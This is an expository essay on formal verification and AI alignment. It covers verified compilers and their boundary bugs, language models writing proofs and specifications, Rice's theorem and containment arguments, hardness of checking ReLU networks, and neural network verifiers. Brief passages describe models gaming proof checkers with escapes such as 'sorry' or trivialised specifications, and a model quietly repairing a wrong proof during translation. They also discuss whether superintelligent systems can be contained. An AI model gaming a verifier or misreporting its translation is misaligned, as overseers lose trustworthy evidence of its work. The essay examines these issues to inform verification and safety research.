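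A verified compiler comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves in a way that the source program allows. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed in Coq, has such a proof, and outsiders have tried hard to find bugs in the compiler. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool the researchers wrote to generate random C programs. If two compilers translate the same valid program and the results behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

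Yang and colleagues also found wrong-code errors in CompCert at first, but these came from parts outside the proof. In the middle end, the stage that transforms and optimises the program, they found bugs in all the other compilers but none in CompCert. They then spent about six CPU-years testing the version under development in early 2011 without finding any wrong code. This is unusually good evidence for the value of proof, because the researchers used the same tests on verified and unverified compilers and had no stake in CompCert's success.

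### Where bugs remained

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues report 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found the bugs by reading the code and running tests. Many were serious, and some crashed servers or returned incorrect results.

All the bugs were at the boundary between verified and unverified parts: in the specification, in the shim, or in auxiliary tools. Faria (2017), writing on a mailing list for system-safety engineers, quoted this finding and warned against concluding that the proofs were worthless. The researchers had also spent more than eight months searching for faults in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate and the main subject of the proofs, and found none.

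The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* add that a specification may promise too little or too much, and mention "at most once" as an example. Suppose a customer's computer sends an order to transfer £100, receives no reply because the network dropped it, and sends the order again. The bank wants its servers to carry out the order at most once. If the specification omits this requirement, a system that transfers £200 can still be fully verified.

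These bugs resemble the empty-list program on a larger scale. The proofs were correct, but people had misjudged either what to prove or what lay outside the proof. Teams can therefore concentrate their testing on a few thousand lines of shim and specification. This makes the faults easier to look for than faults that could be anywhere, although no theorem limits how much damage they do.

### Proofs that nobody reads

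Long before these projects, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that verification could not give people confidence in software. (Richard Lipton is not the Lipton who defined simulatability.) In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem through the scrutiny of colleagues rather than because it has a formal derivation. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to students, simplify it and use it in other work, and errors come to light along the way. The paper cited the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which were ignored. It argued that program proofs would get even less attention, because they are long, dull and specific to one program.

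As predicted, hardly anyone has read the 200,000 lines of proof about seL4 from beginning to end. The usual reply is that nobody needs to, because the proof assistant's kernel checks every step. Social checking can then focus on that kernel, which is much smaller than the proof. Every user of a proof assistant depends on the same kernel, experts can study its code, and others can write a second kernel and run old proofs through it. A kernel may have a bug, but the bug would let a faulty proof through only if a mistake in the proof happened to exploit it.

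CompCert is hard to reconcile with the view that unread proofs provide no assurance. Forty years after Richard Lipton's paper, a post on his blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), discussed the compiler and included the passage about six CPU-years of fruitless testing.

Another part of the 1979 argument has lasted better. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis observed that people's wishes for a program are informal while the program is formal, so there has to be a step from one to the other that no formal proof can cover. A proof assistant's kernel doesn't help with that step. People have to read and argue about whether "in order" is an adequate account of sorting, just as the paper described them doing with theorems.

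### Proofs written by language models

The seL4 team wrote 27 lines of proof for each line of code, an effort few organisations could match. Language models have begun to make such proofs easier to produce. Bursuc and colleagues gave models a formal specification and asked for both a program and a proof that the program meets it, a task they call vericoding. In most cases a model had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. The models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks differ between the three sets, so the languages cannot be ranked from these figures. Most tasks involve a single function and are therefore much smaller than verifying an operating system.

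Progress has been quick. DafnyBench, an older benchmark, tests whether models can restore missing hints so that Dafny can verify an existing program. The best result in the original study was about 68%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a later run in which the strongest single model reached about 89%, and at least one model succeeded on 96% of the programs. These two later figures come from 2025 models, which newer models have since surpassed.

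Checking for gaps matters more when a model writes the proof, because a training procedure or retry loop that rewards acceptance by the verifier rewards any way of getting it. Bursuc and colleagues screened every answer for known ways around the verifier, such as "sorry", and for others that models had used during the experiments. They also used models to translate specifications between languages, and had to check for translations that replaced a complicated condition with "true". They inspected a sample by hand and found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions. In some of these, the translation had lost a condition, and in others, the original writers had omitted one.

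### Does the statement match the intent?

If models write the specification as well as the proof, somebody still has to compare the specification with what the user wanted. Amster and colleagues measured how well models make this comparison. Part of their benchmark is a set of 62 short Dafny programs from textbooks, each with a description in English and a contract, the formal conditions that the program must meet. It also includes 182 versions with a deliberate fault in the description or the contract. Dafny verified all 182. In one, the description calls for removing the first element of an array, but the contract calls for removing the last.

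When a model saw the description and the contract side by side, it wrongly rejected 20% of the faithful contracts and missed a quarter of the cases in which the fault was in the description. Amster and colleagues suspected that a reader who already knows the aim tends to find it in the formal text. So in their tool, one model translates the contract into English without seeing the description, and a second model compares the translation with the description. On the Dafny examples, the tool accepted 91.7% of the faithful contracts and caught 94.5% of the faulty ones. Much of the gain may be temporary, because with the strongest model they tried, a variant of the tool had almost no advantage over a single well-briefed model.

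People could take the same precaution by reading a paper's theorem before its title. But the precaution doesn't catch a requirement missing from both the specification and the user's description, because the tool only compares the two. If both say only that a sorting program's output must be in order, they match, even though a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy them.

Another danger is that a model shown the program may copy its bugs into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,403 short, human-written C programs from programming contests, each with the text of the problem, and asked for a specification. The researchers did not tell the models that 903 of the programs gave wrong answers. A wrong program should fail verification against a faithful specification, but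 some passed because the specification was too weak to exclude the error or had copied it. For example, if the task is to return the largest of three numbers and the program ignores the third, it would pass against a specification that is too weak ("the output is one of the three numbers") or one that copies the bug ("the output is the larger of the first two").

Wang and colleagues tried having the model work out the conditions from the problem text before it saw the code, then revise them over several rounds. This did not fully solve the problem. Another method, in which a model reasons about the program in ordinary language without a formal proof, better predicted whether a program met its requirement. For these small programs, adding a formal verifier made the overall judgement worse because it lent certainty to a comparison with the wrong conditions.

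Reported success at writing specifications depends heavily on how researchers grade them. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that breaks a description into small requirements, generates tests for each one, and repairs any clause that fails. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the method scored 86.6% on the VERINA benchmark. By contrast, *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports very low success rates, even for the best models, when the model must prove its specification equivalent to a reference version. Part of that difficulty lies in the proof rather than the specification, but tests can miss any misunderstanding that nobody thought to test for.

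### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

A much larger trial of machine-written proof began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried about the majority that have no Lean proof.

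The first errors appeared within a day of the manuscripts' release. OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a wrong sign, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The mistake invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought the company should have released the Lean-checked manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A proof assistant's kernel would reject a step that depends on a wrong sign, so one might expect a Lean proof to guarantee that the accompanying paper has no such errors.

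Lean's acceptance of a formal proof does not show that the written proof it was translated from is correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. One of their examples uses the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. (At *x* = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1.) The chatbot returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and the kernel accepted it, although the written proof was still wrong. A test that checks only whether Lean accepts the result would count this repair as a successful translation.

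In September, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The result would settle one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay critical of the announcement, the proof took 88 hours and a second model wrote the Lean version in another 17. As of 20 September, the essay had found no announcement that an outsider had compiled the code on a clean machine, audited its axioms and imports, and confirmed that the formal statements were those of the prize problem. These are roughly the checks that people still have to make when they don't need to read the proof itself.

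Bastounis and his co-authors found that the Lean code and the paper differ in substance. At one point the paper bounds a function using four additional derivatives (rates of change), while the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. At another, both the bound and the method of reaching it differ. The researchers take no position on whether the paper is correct. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI has replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, as Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

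This matters little to readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, once the statement and axioms have passed inspection. But anyone who wants to know *why* it is true must rely on a paper that no kernel has checked. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that such papers need ordinary peer review, which seems right. The same caution would apply to an AI system that came with a proof about its behaviour and an explanation in plain English. The proof would not support the explanation unless someone had established that the two matched.

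### What carries over to trained networks

A proof assistant can in principle handle theorems about a trained network, since every weight is on record. Anyone checking the delivery robot's speed limit could read the theorem and its definitions and rely on the kernel to check the proof, however many weights the network has. Finding such a proof for a large network is a separate problem and may not be feasible. Automatic verifiers for networks approach this problem with their own methods. If models keep getting better at writing proofs, proofs about networks may take less work, as has happened with ordinary programs, and people would then mainly need to choose and read the specification.

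For claims about goals, the hard part is writing a specification that doesn't come from the program under test. The seL4 team had an abstract description of the kernel, and the CompCert team had the definition of the C language. Developers often train a network because they cannot write such a specification. A language model could propose one after studying the network, but the results of Wang and colleagues are a warning against relying on it. If the delivery robot has learned to follow the yellow marks, a specification drawn from its behaviour might well be "the robot goes to the yellow mark", and the robot would pass verification against it.

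The developers could write a better, precise specification themselves, requiring that in every building of a stated class, the robot reach the recipient's desk in at least 95% of runs. If the class includes buildings whose marks are in the wrong places, a robot that follows marks will fail. A proof that a robot meets this specification would be very valuable, but it would cover only the buildings in the class. A robot whose goal matches the intended one only in those buildings would still pass. People reading the theorem would have to decide whether the class is broad enough and whether its simulated corridors, doors and pedestrians are close enough to real ones.

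## Theorems on what verification and observation can establish

A developer who has written a specification for the delivery robot might want a program that can correctly decide whether any robot's software meets it. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no program can do this for all software. This result does not show that verifying a powerful AI system is impossible, although some writers on AI conclude that it does. A separate group of theorems concerns inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Those theorems apply even to an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every situation.

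### Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Running the program cannot always settle this, because one that is still going after a week may stop tomorrow or never. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer correctly in every case. If a checker that always answered correctly existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, running forever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker would then be wrong about that program whichever verdict it gave.

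Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost everything we might want to know about a program's behaviour. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it. According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property. Keeping to a speed limit is such a property. Containing the word "if" is not a semantic property, and a text search can check for it.

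The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Imagine that a company sells a tool that decides, for any robot controller, whether the robot will ever throw a parcel down the stairs. Someone who wants to know whether a program *M* stops could build this controller:

1. Deliver the next parcel properly.
2. Run *M* for one more step.
3. If *M* has stopped, throw the next parcel down the stairs. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

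Given an endless supply of parcels, the robot throws one if and only if *M* stops. The tool's verdict on the controller would therefore show whether *M* stops, and the same construction works for every *M*. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every *M*, so the tool cannot exist. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which covers every non-trivial semantic property. The proof uses a program that waits for *M* to stop and then acts like a program that has the property.

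Alfonseca and colleagues applied this argument to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). They concluded that containment would not be certain even if people had already written down a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language, because deciding whether an arbitrary program will harm people is as hard as the halting problem.

### What the theorem leaves open

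Undecidability means that no single procedure can give the right answer for every program in an infinite set, but it doesn't prevent anyone from finding the answer for one of them. The seL4 team proved what its microkernel does without contradicting Rice's theorem, because the proof covers only that microkernel. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the same point about the containment proof, which holds only for arbitrary programs.

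Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* concludes more strongly that a superintelligence cannot be completely contained, since it could carry out any computation. But containing a system does not require judging every program it might run correctly. People could refuse to run any program that comes without a proof of safety. This would keep out every harmful program, provided the proofs were about the right property, but it would also keep out many harmless ones, including the parcel-throwing controller whenever *M* never stops but nobody can prove it.

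This policy is *sound*, meaning it never approves a false claim, but it is not *complete*, because it leaves some true claims unsettled. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, show that the unsettled claims must include some that people can prove. They consider a system *A* that labels programs "always stops" or "does not always stop", or abstains, and never gives a false label. They construct a program *G* that takes as input a program *P* and a record of *A*'s work on *P*. If the record is genuine and ends in "always stops", *G* runs *P* on *G*'s own input and outputs something different from *P*'s result. Otherwise *G* stops at once.

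If *A* never errs, *G* always stops, because it runs *P* only when *A* has certified that *P* stops. Yet *A* can never certify this about *G*. If it did, someone could give *G* its own text and the record of that verdict, and *G* would have to output something different from its own output. So anyone who trusts *A* can prove that *G* stops, while *A* has to abstain. Panigrahy and Sharan present this as a conflict between accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning, all strictly defined. People can prove that *G* stops only because they trust *A*, and a second verifier with "*A* is accurate" among its axioms could certify *G* too. A developer loses little if a verifier declines to judge one contrived program.

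Rice's theorem may not apply to the traits people care about. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) replied to Alfonseca and colleagues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral are decidable. Whether it applies to goals depends largely on how a goal is defined. If having a goal requires an explicit search inside the robot, two robots with identical behaviour could differ in whether they have one, and Rice's theorem would not apply because it concerns only input and output. That would not make the question easy, since other theorems cover a program's inner workings. For example, whether a program ever reaches a particular line of its code is undecidable in general.

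Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, take Rice's theorem as a reason to design systems for proof from the start instead of examining arbitrary ones afterwards. A developer would start with a few components proven to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. In one of their designs, a "judge" program checks each of a network's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a default output it accepts. For the delivery robot, a few lines of code could reduce every speed command above 2 metres per second to 2. The proof would cover only those lines, so nobody would need to understand the network.

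This works well for a speed limit because the judge is easy to write. Nobody knows how to write one that can tell from a single wheel command whether the robot is trying to deliver its parcel. Melo and colleagues also warn that the guarantee can fail when a model runs in a loop, as AI agents do, because the judge checks one output at a time and the loop may never end. They suggest forcing the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

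Melo and colleagues add that once a system always halts, its other properties become decidable. This also requires a limit on the length of the input. For example, a program could receive a text of *n* words, run another program, *M*, for *n* steps, and misbehave if *M* halts within them. The first program halts on every text, but deciding whether it misbehaves on any of them means deciding whether *M* ever halts, which is the halting problem. Their main example does limit the input. It is a network with a fixed input of *L* bits, so a checker could try all 2^*L* inputs and compare each output with the specification.

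Checking a language model on every possible input is feasible only in principle. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, different inputs of ten tokens, which is roughly the length of a short sentence. A computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need about 3 × 10²¹ years, more than 200 billion times the age of the universe. Each further token multiplies the time by 50,000.

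### Why bounded checks can still be hard

Trying every input ignores the network's structure, and a method that uses this structure might rule out vast numbers of inputs at once. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) investigated how well such methods can do in the worst case. They studied networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into 0. The problem was to determine whether any input within stated limits leads to an output within stated limits. For the robot, this could mean checking whether any permitted sensor reading leads to a speed above 2 metres per second. If none does, the robot is safe in this respect.

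Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here, checking a solution only requires running the network on the proposed input. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, so a quick way to solve it would give a quick way to solve all the others. Most computer scientists believe that no quick way exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

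The proof hides a logic puzzle in a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause is true. Each letter becomes an input to the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not *c*" as 1 − *c*, and it computes a clause with the three terms *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ as

1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)).

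This is 0 if all three terms are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network then adds up the clause values. With 40 clauses, the output can reach 40 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a quick way to verify that the output always stays below 40 would also be a quick way to establish that a puzzle has no solution.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in the original proof. One flaw arises because a network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true, even in a puzzle without a solution. Katz and colleagues had added extra units to exclude such values, but 0.5 satisfies their condition. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof, so the result stands. They also showed that the problem remains just as hard, in this sense, for networks with a single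 hidden layer and one output. They separately proved the same for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. If someone knew whether each unit was passing on its input or returning 0, the whole network would reduce to ordinary linear equations, and standard methods could finish the check quickly. With *n* units there are up to 2^*n* combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues still proved several properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, because their software could rule out most of the combinations without examining them. NP-completeness implies only that no quick method can check every network (if P ≠ NP), so experiments are needed to find out whether the networks people actually train are hard to check.

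### "No Certificate for Alignment"

A preprint from March 2026 by an independent researcher combines these results into a much broader claim. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can have all of the following properties when it checks whether AI systems are aligned, that is, whether they behave as a formal objective requires:

- soundness: it never approves a misaligned system;
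- completeness: it never rejects an aligned one;
- tractability: its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

Agarwal assumes that the systems to be checked include large ReLU networks and, for the strongest claim, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that can carry out any computation. Agarwal also assumes that for any finite set of tests, there are two systems that behave identically on every test but have different alignment scores.

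The first of Agarwal's two theorems is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. If P ≠ NP, this follows from NP-completeness for verifiers that must handle every ReLU network and the kind of property that Katz and colleagues studied. Agarwal states the theorem for any non-trivial alignment property, which is too broad. Rice's theorem covers all non-trivial semantic properties, but an NP-completeness result for one kind of property does not extend to all others. For example, whether a network gives a stated output for one stated input is a non-trivial property, but running the network once is enough to check it. For transformers that can carry out any computation, Agarwal relies on Rice's theorem, but grants that it does not apply to deployed language models, whose context windows and numerical precision are finite.

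According to the second theorem, a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. The argument is that a verifier can test only finitely many inputs in limited time. By assumption, some aligned system and some misaligned one give the same answers on all of those tests, so the verifier must treat them alike and, if it is sound, reject both.

This proof assumes the verifier sees only outputs, but Agarwal's definition gives it the system itself. This matters in the paper's own example, where a system receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold *θ*. The system counts as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. A system with *θ* = 0.04 is aligned and one with *θ* = 0.06 is not, and tests can tell them apart only on inputs between those two values. But a verifier that can read *θ* only has to compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and very fast. Even a verifier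 that sees only outputs could test the input 0.05, which gives the right verdict unless *θ* is exactly 0.05. Agarwal also derives a minimum number of aligned systems that a verifier must miss after *n* tests, but this bound depends on choosing the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the tests are fixed.

Agarwal also claims that the two barriers are independent, so the second would remain even if P = NP. This is true for verifiers that see only outputs. But if P = NP, a verifier with access to the weights could be fast, sound and complete on the problem that Katz and colleagues posed.

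In a small experiment in the paper, Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square, then applied interval bound propagation, a fast method that computes guaranteed but loose limits on each layer's values. The method certified regions of up to 49% of the square's area and was inconclusive from 64% upwards. The network is far too small to support Agarwal's claim that this empirically confirms the paper's result. With two inputs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so an exact check would be easy. At most, the experiment shows that interval bound propagation is loose. It may not show even that, because the network was 95% accurate on a grid of test points and may have output less than 0.5 somewhere in the square.

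The paper's argument would not justify its title even if both theorems held for every verifier. Completeness requires a verifier to recognise *every* aligned system, but a developer needs a certificate for only one and can choose or train that system with the proof in mind. The familiar point still holds that good answers on any number of test inputs prove nothing about other inputs unless we know something about how the system produces its answers. Agarwal also sensibly advises developers to state which inputs a safety claim covers and which of the three properties they have given up.

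### Many rewards fit one behaviour

Everything so far concerns properties that somebody has already written down. To find an unknown goal, researchers can look for a reward that would explain an agent's behaviour, a task called *inverse reinforcement learning*. (In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, and training searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible.) Researchers describe the behaviour as a *policy*, a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation.

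Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and there are always many. A reward of 0 for every outcome makes all policies equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Doubling a reward that fits gives another that fits. If a policy is optimal for each of two rewards, it is also optimal for their sum. A mouse that always runs to the right-hand square, where the cheese is, may therefore value the cheese, the square or both.

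Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences. Changing the environment can resolve much of the rest, just as moving the cheese distinguishes a mouse that wants it from one that likes the right-hand square. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites a result by Amin and Singh that an observer who sees the optimal behaviour in a rich enough set of environments can work out the reward, apart from such changes of scale. But this holds only if the agent acts optimally.

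### Three agents that act alike

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy. All of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases belong to the planner. They also let the observer know the entire policy, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. The observer still cannot tell which planner and which reward produced the policy, as three versions of the delivery robot illustrate:

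| Robot | Reward for each delivery | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 | takes the action that is best for its reward | delivers |
| Anti-rational | −1 | takes the action that is worst for its reward | delivers |
| Indifferent | 0 | follows a fixed rule | delivers |

The anti-rational robot loses a point for each delivery but makes deliveries anyway, because it always picks the option with the lowest reward. Formally, if a planner *p* turns the reward *R* into a policy, then the reversed planner −*p*, which treats every reward as its negative, turns −*R* into the same policy. The two pairs therefore produce the same behavior in every building, including ones not yet designed. Because a planner can also ignore its reward, any reward is compatible with any policy.

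An observer who has seen the robot's whole policy can predict its deliveries without knowing which description is right. The choice matters when someone acts on the inferred reward. An assistant that took the robot to be anti-rational, and wanted to help it get what it values, would hide the parcels. Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly thinking of AI systems that infer what people want and then pursue it, where reversing the sign of the reward could be disastrous. The choice also matters when the observer has seen only part of the policy and has to extrapolate, which is always the case in practice. An observer who thinks the robot wants parcels to arrive can make predictions about a new building, but one who thinks it follows a fixed rule can't unless they know the rule.

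### Why simplicity does not decide

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference does not help here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, called its Kolmogorov complexity, *K*.

Take the simplest planner *p* and reward *R* that fit the policy *π*. A short instruction, "apply *p* to *R*", produces *π*. Another short instruction turns *π* into the indifferent planner *p_π*, which ignores its reward and always returns *π*, and pairs it with a reward of 0. The indifferent explanation is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one:

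*K*(*p_π*, 0) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c*,

where *c* is the length of those extra instructions. The same reasoning applies to a rational agent that gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever *π* prescribes and 0 for anything else, and to that agent's anti-rational twin. Turning any explanation into its anti-rational twin costs only two minus signs, so simplicity can hardly favour either.

The size of *c* depends on the programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the intended explanation takes one symbol and every other explanation takes thousands. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They also show that the problem remains even if the measure of complexity includes running time.

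Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative support, that the right explanation of a person is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would reject it. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a human planner would have to include the size of every such bias. What people regard as rational also varies between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to the next. The conjecture is less convincing for a delivery robot, which may be nearly optimal at a simple task and so have a simple true explanation, although the two minus signs add as little complexity for a robot as for a person.

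The indifferent explanation, which sets the reward to 0, can also describe how the robot plans. If the robot plans its routes, the shortest program for its "fixed rule" may well contain a map, a destination and a search for the shortest path. The search is still there when we call the whole program a rule. We might therefore still learn something about the mechanism by preferring short programs, even though that preference cannot determine which part to call the goal.

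### What could narrow the answer

People constantly judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about rewards and planners that they did not get from observation alone. A common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning is that agents are noisily rational, meaning they choose each action with probability proportional to *e*^*v*, where *v* is the action's value to them. An action worth 2 is then about seven times as likely as an action worth 0. This assumption rules out the anti-rational agent, but it misreads what people want when they make the same mistake repeatedly. For example, a student who puts off an essay every night would seem to want it to be late.

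A weaker assumption may be enough for the delivery robot, namely that it does better by its own reward than it would by acting at random. This excludes the anti-rational robot, which does as badly as possible, and the indifferent robot, for which every action is equally good. It still allows a robot whose reward is for doing whatever it does. To rule that out, we could also require goals to be about outcomes, such as where the parcels end up, rather than the robot's own movements. These assumptions seem reasonable, but we could not confirm them by watching the robot, however long we watched.

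Once they are in place, varied environments become useful again. For example, a building with misplaced yellow marks can show which of the two goals a robot has. But no building can distinguish the three robots in the table, because they act the same way everywhere.

Access to the inside of the system provides a different kind of information. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand, three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet rather than folding, so the better hand will win the money.

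Perhaps Alice wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the programs can see which Alice wants the money.

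Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this works only if the names in the program are accurate. If the variable labelled as Alice's chance of winning actually held her chance of losing, the same code would mean that she had the opposite goal. Trained networks have no variable names at all.

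## Automated verification of trained networks

Checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, but that result doesn't establish how hard it is to check the networks people train. Neural network verifiers are programs that attempt this automatically. Given a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, a verifier tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set or to find an input that violates it. If it does neither in the time allowed, the result is inconclusive.

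### Bounds and splits

A verifier cannot run a network on every number between 0 and 1, so it calculates limits that hold for all of them. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper limit on each neuron's value, layer by layer.

Suppose a network has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1. Two neurons both compute ReLU(*x*), and the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's. The two values are always equal, so the output is always 0. We want to prove that it stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

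Interval arithmetic gives each neuron the range 0 to 1, and these ranges put the output between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This interval contains the true output but is too wide for the proof. The calculation treats the neurons as independent, so it includes the impossible case where the first is 0 and the second is 1.

Splitting the input range gives tighter limits. If *x* is between 0 and 0.5, so is each neuron's value, and the output lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The other half, from 0.5 to 1, gives the same result. With ten equal pieces the limits shrink to ±0.1, which completes the proof. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Splitting the range of each of five inputs into ten makes 100,000 pieces, and a small colour photograph supplies 3,072 inputs.

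A better method keeps each neuron's limits as a formula in *x*. ReLU(*x*) equals *x* whenever *x* is not negative, so both neurons equal *x*, and the output is *x* − *x* = 0. This proves the property without splitting.

The formula is exact here only because *x* never changes sign. If *x* can be anything from −1 to 1, the graph of ReLU(*x*) bends at 0 and no straight line matches it. The verifier can instead enclose the graph between two lines, with (*x* + 1)/2 as an upper bound and *x*/2 as a lower bound. The output is then at most (*x* + 1)/2 − *x*/2 = 0.5 and, by the same reasoning, at least −0.5. A flat lower line at 0 would give limits of ±1, so good tools search for the slope that gives the tightest limits.

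Splitting at the bend gives the exact difference. To the left of 0 both neurons output 0, and to the right both output *x*, so the difference is 0 on each side. Researchers call this combination of splitting and bounding *branch and bound*. Given enough time, it can settle any question of this kind about a ReLU network, but each bend can double the number of cases.

The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) covers several other ways to describe a layer's possible values, including shapes called zonotopes and polyhedra that record how neurons depend on each other. A more detailed shape gives tighter limits but takes longer to compute. According to the textbook, loose limits can lead to "stupid mistakes", but the approach works well in practice.

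### What the competition's properties require

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared these tools since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on thirteen tools from eleven teams. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and lost none for running out of time.

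One benchmark uses the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied, each with about 13,000 weights. Each network takes five inputs that describe the situation of the two aircraft and scores five instructions, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. The system issues the instruction with the lowest score. One property to be verified is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a given range of distances, angles and speeds.

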